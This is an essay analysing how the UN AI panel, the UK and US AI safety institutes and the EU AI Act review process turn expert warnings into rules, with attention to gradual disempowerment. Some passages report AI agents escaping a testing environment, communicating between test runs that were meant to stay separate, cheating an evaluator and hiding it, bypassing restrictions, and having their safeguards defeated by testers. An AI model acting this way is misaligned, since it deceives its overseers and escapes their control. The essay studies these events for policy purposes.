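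The panel is more guarded about benefits, which it describes as real but dependent on local conditions. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and this prevented blindness because clinics were already there to treat the patients it identified. Findings on jobs are mixed. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by about 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes the contrast as evidence that institutions shape how the same technology affects work.

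### Power, dependence and autonomy

Several passages bear on whether people are losing influence, and they differ a good deal in strength.

| Subject | What the panel reports | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Control of AI development | Companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025 | A measurement |
| Political power | Concentrated AI capabilities could enable "authoritarian capture" and weaken democratic accountability | A possibility in the summary, a "foundational" threat in the chapter on democracy |
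| Wages | Workers' share of income could fall from about 60% towards zero | One scenario, in which AI automates more than about 80% of tasks |
| National dependence | Countries that rely on foreign AI may lose practical control over its standards and safeguards | A qualified judgement |
| Personal autonomy | Evidence of AI's effects is "still emerging" | An admitted gap |

The panel's economic passages come closest to the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which governments become less responsive as they depend less on people's work and taxes. The panel notes that a shift of income from workers to the owners of capital could cause fiscal problems in countries that tax labour. But it treats this as a budget problem and doesn't ask whether governments would still respond to citizens if they no longer depended on taxing wages. It lists what happens to taxes on labour among the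 questions that "may warrant deeper study".

The panel's discussion of democracy relies heavily on persuasion experiments. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting added as much as another 27%. In one laboratory study, a model built to persuade moved opposition voters by as much as 25 percentage points. These effects are large, but people in a laboratory have agreed to read what the model writes. Outside the laboratory, people can stop reading, and they also hear from friends, newspapers and rival campaigns.

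The best-controlled evidence on dependence comes from schools. A 2025 experiment gave nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye different kinds of AI help with mathematics. On practice problems, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than students without AI, and those with a tutoring system that offered only hints did 127% better. On a later test, the ordinary chatbot's users did worse than the students who had practised without AI. The tutor's hints reduced this harm. The experiment shows that people can lose a skill, or never gain it, while appearing to improve, but it doesn't show that they lose any say over their schools or their government.

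The panel also writes about countries becoming dependent on foreign AI. A government that runs its services on foreign models and cloud computing may be unable to inspect the AI, adapt it or keep it if the supplier withdraws. This loss of influence is fairly visible, because a ministry can count its foreign contracts, and the influence passes to people in another country. Gradual disempowerment is a more general worry, in which people in the supplying country could lose influence as well.

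### A partial flag

The body of the report doesn't use the term "gradual disempowerment". The panel describes most of its elements, including falling demand for labour, concentrated power, damaged public debate and personal dependence on AI, but it does so in separate chapters and doesn't consider whether they reinforce one another. A reader who already knew the theory could infer a warning from these chapters, but a minister reading the executive summary would probably come away worried about rogue agents, deepfakes and unequal access.

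In its list of gaps, the panel writes that the path from individual interactions with AI to effects on society "remains poorly understood", and that existing studies capture snapshots but not the "cumulative trajectory". It places the subject among those on which it can't yet draw confident scientific conclusions. Gradual disempowerment would be a cumulative change, so the panel has in effect reported that the research needed to confirm or dismiss it doesn't exist yet. As a remedy, the panel suggests that national statistical offices update their systems and get more data from AI developers so that countries can track effects on jobs, wages and the distribution of income.

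Identifying this gap in what is known is useful, but it isn't enough to serve as an alarm. The panel doesn't report that people are losing influence, name a level at which governments should worry, or commit to checking again. It leaves others to investigate the gap.

Guterres went further than the scientists. At the launch he warned that if AI keeps advancing without shared rules, governments and the public will lose influence over where it leads, according to the UN's *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). His single conclusion for governments was "Do not wait." As a politician, he was free to recommend policy, but the report he was presenting doesn't contain the finding about lost influence in that form.

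### Geneva and the road to 2027

The resolution also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days at which the panel presents its report. The first meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after the report came out, so officials had little time to study it or agree on a position. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

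The meeting's two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a non-binding summary that identified four areas of emerging agreement. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the first two as AI's promise for development and the persistent gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills. CADE also lists human rights and the protection of children among the recurring themes. Poorer countries have good reason to put access first, because they lack AI tools and so face little risk of becoming too dependent on them. But this priority means the forum that receives the panel's warnings spends much of its time on how to spread AI faster.

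It is hard to tell whether any government has changed a rule because of the report, since ministries don't have to cite the source of the findings they use. Official bodies do read the panel's work. In October 2026, *When AI Agents Cross the Line*, a commentary by Lebanon's National Human Rights Commission, discussed the panel's later brief on AI agents at length and treated it as a "scientific warning". The commentary doesn't change any rule, but it may give lawmakers an argument. The European Commission could count the panel among the "other relevant bodies or sources" whose findings it must consider in its yearly review of the AI Act.

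The UN (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027, and the second Dialogue is due in New York that May. The meeting's co-chairs must also consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI, which will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact. This is the closest the UN process comes to a revision trigger, because it requires someone to act on a fixed schedule. This step leads to a shared list of priorities, and any rule would still have to come from national governments or a separate treaty.

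### A brief on one incident

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a testing environment. According to the brief, the models had also communicated between test runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The panel relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and on an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It made no recommendations but reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options.

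The panel's brief shows that an assessment can name a company, although naming OpenAI started no proceedings against it. The brief is valuable because a global panel is well placed to compare incidents. As the panel points out, no single company or country sees enough of them to recognise every emerging pattern.

In its brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is careful about the future and gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. In the press release, the panel was much blunter, writing that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Officials who read only the press release will have received a stronger warning than the panel meant the evidence in the brief to support.

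Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to the panel's choice of case and to its explanation. They argue that the agents did what their training and surroundings made likely, and that a company was at fault for securing its tests badly. They say that talk of agents that "cheat" and lose control presents corporate negligence as a technical mystery, when ordinary liability law would already justify action. The panel did acknowledge in its press release that the immediate lesson was about the neglect of basic cybersecurity. Tucker and colleagues are still right that the framing matters, because it affects which rule a government would consider changing. Lawmakers might regulate training if the fault lies in training methods, or they could make companies pay for the damage if it lies in careless management.

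The panel's freedom to choose subjects could lead it to examine slow harms or to neglect them. A dramatic incident gave it a reason to write quickly, but gradual disempowerment may never give it such a reason. The panel has planned briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, and courts and financial markets are possible further subjects. None of these briefs is about people's influence over institutions. But the list is open, and the panel has offered to take on tasks that member states set, so a group of governments could request a brief on that subject without changing the resolution.

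### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, is an older counterpart to the UN panel. Bengio chairs it too. Its full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026, and they concentrate on general-purpose AI and its risks, which they cover in more depth than the UN panel does. The UN panel covers a wider field, including farming, education and the languages that AI serves badly, and the General Assembly appointed its members by vote. The panel cites the report repeatedly, including for its account of the dilemma of having to act before the evidence is clear.

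The two reports draw on much of the same research and share a chair, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations of the same warning. The UN panel adds reach, because a government that took no part in the Bletchley process may pay more attention to experts it helped to appoint.

The older International AI Safety Report added two short "Key Updates" in late 2025 because a year had proved too long to wait between editions. The October update covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the November update covered technical safeguards and risk management. The UN's thematic briefs do a similar job, but so far the panel has used them to examine a single event. An update on a whole field is more likely than a brief on one event to pick up gradual changes.

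Assessments of this kind can anticipate a danger. In February 2026 Bengio discussed the new edition with ministers and other experts, in a session summarised in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers* (2026). Asked what had changed since the previous year, he pointed to agents that run for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact with one another under less human oversight. About three months later, in May, OpenAI's agents began bypassing their restrictions. The experts had identified the danger in general terms, and the company found the particular case itself.

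If people slowly lose influence over the institutions that govern and employ them, measuring the same things each year would help more than publishing faster. Both reports track models' abilities with test scores that readers can compare over time, but neither has a similar series of measurements for people's influence. The UN panel could start one in its 2027 report if somebody collects the data.

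## AI safety institutes as testers and advisers

AI safety institutes produce their own evidence, unlike the UN panel, which can only review evidence from others. They employ full-time researchers, build their own testing software and often test new models before public release. They also work inside governments, so their warnings can more easily reach people who can propose laws.

The two main AI safety institutes are Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both were called AI Safety Institutes until 2025.

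### What testers can see

The British institute can repeat the same kind of measurement year after year, which helps it spot trends. In September, the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), cited one such series to Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update*. The length of the hacking tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, a pace of about fivefold growth per year (2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3). The newest models were ahead of that trend. A panel of part-time members would struggle to maintain such a series.

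The AI Security Institute also tracks how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed models, which companies run themselves and can switch off. Recent open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Because nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been downloaded, the lag is roughly how long a country has to prepare after a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model.

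Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Part of its job is to help developers fix such problems, and a company that learns of a flaw before launch has strong reason to fix it. These fixes are probably the quickest response an expert warning about AI ever gets. But they don't change the rules, and lawmakers may never hear that anything needed fixing.

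Testing can cause accidents, a risk that a panel avoids if it only reviews research. One of the summer's incidents happened at the institute, in a test where staff had deliberately given an agent internet access. The institute stopped the work, investigated and published the results. It is now adding real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

### Access by agreement

No statute established the British institute, so ministers can rename or move it without a vote in Parliament. Like the other two institutes compared here, it depends on companies' cooperation.

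| | United Kingdom | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Created by ministers as a directorate of the science department | Set up by the Commerce Department within its standards agency, NIST | Part of a public body, the Information-technology Promotion Agency |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary |
| Main audience | Ministers, security agencies, regulators and developers | Federal agencies and industry | Ministries and companies |
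| Typical publications | Test results, trend reports and experiments | Test results and guidance | Guides to evaluating AI systems |
| Duty on anyone to respond | None | None | None |

Japan's institute, founded in February 2024, acts more as a standards writer than as an early-warning service. Its voluntary guides for companies explain how to evaluate AI systems and how to attack them to find weaknesses.

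Voluntary access to models fell short early in Britain. Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, reported that a parliamentary committee had found the institute unable to test some developers' models before release, despite what companies had agreed at the Bletchley Park summit. By February 2026 ministers thought the problem had been resolved. In oral evidence for the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Narayan called the institute "unparalleled globally" in its access to unreleased models. He saw no reason to change its institutional design but promised to keep the matter under review.

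Seven months later the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. The companies restored access after 17 days, but Britain had no legal means of forcing them to do so.

A statute granting access to models might not have helped much. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of legal powers over access among ten gaps in British AI safety policy, but points out that American and Chinese firms beyond the UK's jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. Parliament could presumably make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company under pressure from Washington could then delay its British launch, and the institute would not get access to the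 model any sooner.

Relying on goodwill also gives the institute a reason to soften its findings, because a developer may be slower to invite back a tester that publishes a damning result. There is no evidence that the British institute has done so, and it has published some unflattering findings. Its testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried, according to its December 2025 report, as the MP Chi Onwurah reminded Narayan at the same hearing.

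### Persuasion and reliance

The institute's research on persuasion is more relevant to whether people are losing influence than hacking tests, which reveal little about it. The largest persuasion study appeared in *Science* in December 2025. The researchers recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and measured how much they agreed with a political statement before and after talking to a chatbot that argued for one side. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 political issues, and included control groups.

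Extra training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and changed instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive, figures that the UN panel later reported. Tailoring arguments to what the model knew about a person had much less effect, which weakens a common fear about chatbots exploiting individual psychology. More than a third of the change in opinion remained a month later. The researchers also checked over 466,000 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate.

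The last result is the most relevant to political influence. Whoever trains a widely used chatbot can make it more persuasive, and its users would probably end up believing more false things as a side effect. But an experiment with short conversations can't show whether a country's people become easier to influence after ten years of talking to chatbots.

The finding reached the UN panel but doesn't appear to have changed any British rule. Narayan's long statement to Parliament about AI risks, made nine months after the finding was published, covers hacking, biosecurity and runaway agents but not political persuasion. The nearest proposal in Parliament would ban "subliminal techniques", but it wouldn't cover the chatbots in the study because they argued openly.

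The institute also surveyed just over 2,000 UK adults for its *Frontier AI Trends Report* and found that a third had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year, with 4% doing so every day. People can use a chatbot for company without depending on it, and a single survey can't show a trend. If the institute repeated the survey every year, it would have something close to the data series on dependence that both international reports lack.

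### New names in London and Washington

Funding for that kind of work depends on the institutes' remits. Peter Kyle, then Britain's science secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In a statement to Parliament on the same day, Kyle (2025) presented these as the team's longstanding priorities and said its work did not centre on free speech or bias. The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

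A year later, Narayan gave the human rights committee a slightly different account, which he described as second-hand. He said that AI increasingly mattered for national security and that the new name had probably helped recruit certain kinds of people.

Critics thought the safety institute's remit had changed. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* cited the safety institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and interpreted the change as a turn towards the military use of frontier AI. Meyer's (2025) *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* emphasised the timing, because the government had just agreed to work with Anthropic on public services. The safety institute tests Anthropic's models, so the government became a partner of a company it was also supposed to examine.

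The persuasion study is weak evidence against the stronger criticism. It came out ten months after the renaming and has little to do with weapons or crime, but experiments on nearly 77,000 people take a long time, so the work may have begun under the old name.

The American change was more openly political. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June that the US institute would become a "pro-innovation, pro-science" centre. Lutnick complained that national security had served as a cover for censorship and regulation, and said that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre would still test commercial models for national security risks.

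Carvao (2025) found this language "somewhat contradictory" because the centre was supposed to uphold security standards without letting them limit anyone. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Later events fit MacKenzie's reading fairly well on security. The centre leads a taskforce on testing AI for national security risks, which started with experts from six departments and agencies. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

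Both governments thus kept their testing institutes and focused them more on security. An official who wanted to study how automation affects citizens' bargaining power would struggle to justify it under either institute's new name. The British institute could justify such work more easily, since it still says its work covers the impacts of advanced AI as well as its capabilities.

The renamings also show how limited the institutes' independence is, because a minister changed each one's public purpose with an announcement. Members of the EU panel at least have fixed terms and tasks described in a regulation.

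### Parliament asks for an AI bill

The British government has been promising legislation for developers of powerful AI models since the King's Speech on 17 July 2024. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that the government at one stage planned to make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn Britain's AI safety institute into an arm's-length body. These changes would have dealt with two of the safety institute's main weaknesses, but no bill appeared.

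On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which draws its members from both Houses of Parliament, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 formal recommendations in the committee's report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). They include prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and a ban on very powerful AI that could cause widespread serious harm or evade human control.

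The institute's evidence seems to have played little part in this. The committee took more than 70 written submissions and held ten oral evidence sessions. Its summary of who gave oral evidence mentions academics, campaigners, technology companies, regulators and the minister, but not the institute. The committee emphasises the harms of sexual deepfakes, prisoner profiling, unfair disciplinary flags on workers and facial recognition in public places. People discovered those harms by suffering them or campaigning for those who did, and a laboratory test of a frontier model would have missed most of them. The institute features most clearly in Onwurah's question about its failed safeguards, which she used to press Narayan on whether it should have a statutory basis.

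The day after the report came out, *The Next Web* covered a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham, the prime minister, to back a ban on superintelligence. Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, had proposed the ban. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. About a week later, Narayan (2026) wrote to another committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", without committing to any of them.

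The government had two months to answer the human rights committee. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed with no commitments. A committee of Parliament can set the government a deadline, which the institute can't, but in this case the deadline had no visible effect.

The business committee drew on the institute more directly, though it had trouble getting a meeting. In September its chair complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a request made in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). An adviser that answers to ministers may not give Parliament priority, although Parliament has to pass the laws. De Zoete did give evidence on 13 October, the same afternoon as former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and representatives of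 four AI companies.

In its report of 18 November, the committee called the institute's work "invaluable" and argued for legislation, citing the institute's reliance on voluntary cooperation more than any particular test result. The committee reasoned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will get access to new models, that incidents will be disclosed, or that a company will act if the institute considers a model less safe than the company does.

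### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

The institute issued its most prominent warning eleven days later, in a letter to Burnham dated 29 November. Its director and research director wrote that nobody knows how to ensure that an AI model consistently behaves as its developers intend. They added that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). They were concerned partly because companies increasingly use AI to build AI. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares.

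Burnham responded within a day, telling a committee of senior MPs on 30 November that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", where AI could improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) attributes this view to his conversations with the institute and with the leaders of AI companies. Those conversations are better evidence of influence than most expert bodies get, but the institute was not the only influence on him. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier, and a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry, probably with AI tools, had just made the subject urgent in the UK.

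The AI Security Institute was more cautious in the *Technical primer* it published under its own name that day. The primer describes the extent and speed of AI research automation as uncertain, and mentions reasons progress could slow. The public could read the letter because Burnham asked for it to be published. A prime minister who disliked the warning could have kept it private, and de Zoete would have had no formal way to object.

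Burnham's answer to the warning was mainly international. He wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
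- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. This is an unusual role for it, because it began by testing models and will now draft standards for governments to negotiate over.

The published account of Burnham's statement promises a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill but doesn't mention an AI bill. The promised bill would tighten cyber security duties for services such as hospitals and power suppliers and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The institute's access therefore remained voluntary, twelve days after a parliamentary committee had asked for legal powers. In practice, the international principles come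 before any AI bill.

There is a reasonable case for that order. The leading models come from abroad, and Narayan had argued in September that no country could deal with the risks alone. A British law that annoyed the American companies might also lead them to withdraw the institute's access. But the G20 works by consensus and can't make law, and its members include the United States, which voted against even appointing the UN's scientific panel. A compact that Washington accepts may be vague. Passing a domestic bill first would have given Britain a working example to offer the other members and protected the institute if the talks failed.

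The institute has helped trigger a speech, a new cabinet committee and a diplomatic plan, but no change in the rules so far. The two parliamentary reports do recommend rule changes, but the institute contributed little to the first. The institute is closest to influencing a binding rule in a narrower area, protections for autonomous AI. Narayan has told Parliament that the government will consider strengthening these through its cyber security guidance and a forthcoming statutory code of practice, with the institute supplying evidence.

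None of this is aimed at gradual disempowerment. Burnham's first guardrail is that AI should do what people want and that somebody should be able to step in when it goes wrong. A bank that replaces its branch staff with software that works perfectly meets that standard, and so does every other employer that does the same.

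## How the EU AI Act is revised, and what counts as evidence

The AI Act obliges the European Commission to check every year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing. This gives it slightly less freedom than the British government, which never has to answer its AI institute's warnings. The Commission published its first such review on 20 May 2026. The review is the best evidence so far of what the Commission accepts as a reason to change the rules, and therefore of what an expert body would have to show it.

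### From guidelines to new legislation

The quickest way to change what the Act requires in practice is for the Commission to revise its guidelines on how it interprets the Act. This requires no change to the Act's text and no vote in Parliament or the Council. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but companies have good reason to follow them because the authorities that can impose fines will probably interpret the Act the same way. The Commission can use guidelines to settle whether a borderline product falls under a ban, but not to extend the ban to a product that the ban's wording plainly excludes.

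Codes of practice do a similar job for general-purpose models. A company can show that it is meeting its duties by following a code that the Commission has judged adequate. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus, made codes easier to update. The Commission could previously approve a code through an implementing act. Now it only has to assess the code, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, and publish the result. If experts identified a new danger, a revised code could fairly soon include a commitment to test for it, though companies could decline to sign.

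The Commission can use delegated acts to change the law itself, within limits. Under Article 7, it can add a high-risk use if the use falls within one of eight areas, such as employment or law enforcement, and poses at least as great a risk as the uses already listed. It can also change the computing threshold in Article 51.

Suppose the Commission wanted to list software that landlords use to screen tenants. It seems to fit the area covering essential services. The Commission would have to show that the software threatens people's rights at least as much as, say, credit scoring, which is already on the list. Parliament and the Council would then have three months to object, and either could extend that period to six. If neither objected, the new use would join the list.

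Everything else needs full legislation, including any change to the bans in Article 5 and any new area in the high-risk list.

| Route | Can it add a high-risk use? | Can it add a ban? | Who decides | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | No | No | The Commission | No fixed time |
| Code of practice | No | No | Its drafters, with the Commission judging whether it is adequate | No fixed time |
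| Delegated act | Yes, within the eight areas | No | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Usually three to six months after adoption |
| Legislation | Yes | Yes | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | About eight months for the omnibus, about three years for the original Act |

The easy routes can still be slow. The Commission published guidelines on the bans in February 2025, the month the bans began to apply. In May 2026 it was still preparing guidelines on high-risk uses, although the rules they explain were due to apply that August.

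### The calendar in Article 112

Besides the yearly review, the European Commission must carry out several broader ones under Article 112:

- By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it considers new areas for the high-risk list, the systems that must tell people they involve AI, and the way authorities supervise the Act.
- By 2 August 2029, and every four years after that, it reviews the whole Act, including whether the EU needs an agency to enforce it.
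- By 2 August 2031, it assesses how enforcement has gone in the first years.

The Commission must carry out the yearly reviews for as long as it has the power to adopt delegated acts. That power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension. The yearly reviews will therefore probably continue well beyond 2029, though either institution could end them.

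The AI Board must supply information for these reviews when the Commission asks. Article 112 doesn't mention the scientific panel, so the panel can contribute only under the provision for other relevant bodies, or informally through the AI Office, which designs the method for the reviews.

The review schedule also fits the panel's expertise poorly. Its members specialise in general-purpose models, but the yearly review covers banned practices and high-risk uses. A full scheduled review of the rules on general-purpose models isn't due until 2029. The Commission can change the computing threshold at any time, but it has no deadline for considering a change.

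When lawmakers passed the omnibus, they did not give the panel a place in the schedule for reviewing the Act. They changed only the rules on the fees that member states pay for the panel's advice. They also required the AI Office to answer within four months when a national authority asks it to act against certain AI systems, and to give reasons if it declines. They did not give the panel a similar right to an answer when it issues an alert.

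### How the first review worked

The AI Act sets out no criteria for adding a ban, so the European Commission had to derive two tests for its review, both of which a practice must meet. The practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights without falling under an existing ban, and other EU laws must not fully cover it. For the high-risk list, the Commission used the criteria in Article 7 and added that a new use needs a demonstrable risk, "not merely technological novelty or public concern".

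The second test for a ban excludes many proposals because the EU already has many laws. One member state suggested considering a ban on AI systems intended to develop or spread malware that could damage critical infrastructure. The Commission thought existing cybersecurity law seemed to cover the danger and marked the idea for monitoring. The suggestion looks more farsighted after the hacking incidents of 2026, but such a ban probably wouldn't have covered them, because OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't built their models to spread malware.

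On 13 May 2025, a little over three months after the bans began to apply, the Commission asked member states whether the list of bans should be amended. A majority of those present saw no need, and nine confirmed this in writing. Seven wrote the same about the high-risk list. They explained that they had no practical experience to go on and that enforcement hadn't started.

A public consultation from 6 June to 18 July 2025 received 547 responses. Companies and associations sent 243 of them, or 44%. Universities, research institutes and think tanks sent 24, though another 28 people replied as individual academics. Just over 10% of respondents proposed new bans, and around 20% wanted additions to the high-risk list or questioned its scope.

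The remaining respondents may not all have been satisfied with the current bans, because the Commission explains in a footnote that it counted people who skipped the question as finding the bans sufficient. The consultation was mainly about how to apply the high-risk rules, so many respondents may have had no interest in the bans. The review doesn't give enough information to work out how many people considered the list of bans and found it adequate.

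The third source was a database of AI incidents run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The database uses AI to collect reports of harm, mainly from the news media. It contained 3,791 incidents for the period from 1 January 2024 to 31 May 2025, and the Commission sorted them into categories:

- Almost half fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws, such as those on copyright and data protection.
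- About 10% concerned products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices and self-driving cars.
- Others involved unlabelled deepfakes, which the Act's transparency rules address, or risks that had not yet caused harm.
- About 30%, or roughly 1,100 incidents, received a closer look. Two-thirds of these had a possible connection with the bans and one-third with the high-risk list.

The Commission acknowledged that the summaries in the database were often too short to show which rule applied, that many incidents happened outside Europe, and that nobody had verified them all. Because the method relies on the media, it also misses harms that journalists don't report. The review found a considerable number of incidents that the existing rules didn't clearly cover, but it gives no exact figures for most categories.

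### What the Commission left for later

The Commission excluded incidents it classed as hypothetical and limited its closer analysis to damage that had occurred or was reasonably likely to result from an incident. A near miss might therefore have counted, but a forecast would not have, and much of what a scientific panel produces is closer to a forecast. Harm that accumulates without a distinct incident wouldn't enter the database at all.

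Requiring evidence of harm makes sense for a ban, which takes a product away from everyone, including those who use it harmlessly, but less sense for deciding what to monitor. The Commission could easily have moved the hypothetical cases to its monitoring list, but it set them aside without reporting how many there were or what they concerned.

The monitoring list includes two subjects related to the concern that people will become dependent on AI. One is AI companions and chatbots that offer emotional support, which one member state and several respondents had raised. The other is addictive design and "dark patterns", interfaces that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In both cases the Commission thought the existing bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people probably covered the worst examples, and other EU laws helped with the rest. It also considered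 suggestions to ban AI-generated personas that deliver political messages, but concluded they didn't appear to meet the threshold.

Monitoring could lead to a rule change if the Commission collects good data. It has promised to pay particular attention to these subjects before its next assessment, and the AI Office is to work on this with national authorities. But the Commission didn't say how much harm would justify a change, or by when it would decide, so an expert on AI companions who wanted to influence the next review would have to guess what evidence would be enough.

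Companions also show the limits of the delegated-act route. The Commission found that most self-help chatbots don't fit any use on the high-risk list. If they don't fit any of the eight areas either, the Commission can't add them by itself. The first scheduled review of the areas is due in 2028.

The evidence was old by the time the review appeared. The incident data ended almost a year before publication, and the consultation had closed ten months before. Most of the drafting was probably complete around the end of 2025, since the Commission describes a policy paper of 12 November 2025 as "recently adopted". It also writes that a fuller evaluation of the bans will be possible once they have applied for at least a year, but they had applied for more than 15 months when the review was published.

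The scientific panel had no part in the review, because the Commission appointed its members twelve days after the review came out. The review doesn't mention the first International AI Safety Report, which had been available since January 2025. The Commission did use the AI Risk Repository, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's catalogue of AI risks, but mainly to help design its analysis of incidents.

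### Waiting for experience

The Commission was cautious mainly because the Act was too new to judge. The bans had applied since February 2025, but authorities could not enforce them until August 2026, and some countries had yet to designate an authority. The high-risk rules did not yet apply. Adding to a list before companies know what the existing entries mean could cause a lot of confusion, and a hasty ban would be hard to reverse because that would take another law.

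This reasoning works better for practices already on the lists than for those missing from them. A regulator will learn very little about AI companions from enforcing the ban on social scoring. The Commission's partial answer is that national authorities will see many products and can report those the lists don't cover, and it has asked them to look out for such cases. But an authority busy with its legal duties may not spend much time on products it has no power over.

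The omnibus will delay this experience further, because it moved the start of the rules for listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Commission must still review the areas by 2 August 2028, when authorities will have applied those rules for only eight months. If it then wants a full year of experience, as it did for the bans, it could postpone any change again. The next scheduled review of the areas would be due in 2032.

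### The gap that lawmakers had already agreed to close

The Commission found only one gap in the bans clear enough to name in its conclusions. Article 5 did not cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission called this a "potential regulatory gap" to analyse further and did not propose a law. Parliament and the Council had already agreed to close the gap.

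| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the omnibus, without a new ban |
| Early March 2026 | The Council's presidency adds a ban to its draft |
| 11 March | Parliament's negotiators add one to theirs |
| 13 March | The Council agrees its position |
| 26 March | Parliament adopts its position |
| By 8 May | The two reach a provisional deal |
| 20 May | The Commission's review names the gap |
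| 16 and 29 June | Parliament and then the Council adopt the law |
| 27 July | The law enters into force |
| 2 December | The ban starts to apply |

The omnibus was an unlikely place for new bans, because the Commission had designed it to solve problems in applying the Act and to lighten the regulatory burden (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). The Council kept most of that proposal but added the bans, according to Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026).

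National governments seem to have taken the first formal step towards a ban. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI* reports that France and Spain backed the addition, with support from Germany and Slovakia. Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps* reports that the MEPs leading the work in Parliament had left a ban out of their first draft, and that other political groups considered adding one. The lead negotiators then included a ban "following the example of the Council", according to Agence Europe's *MEPs finalise their negotiations on report revising AI Act*.

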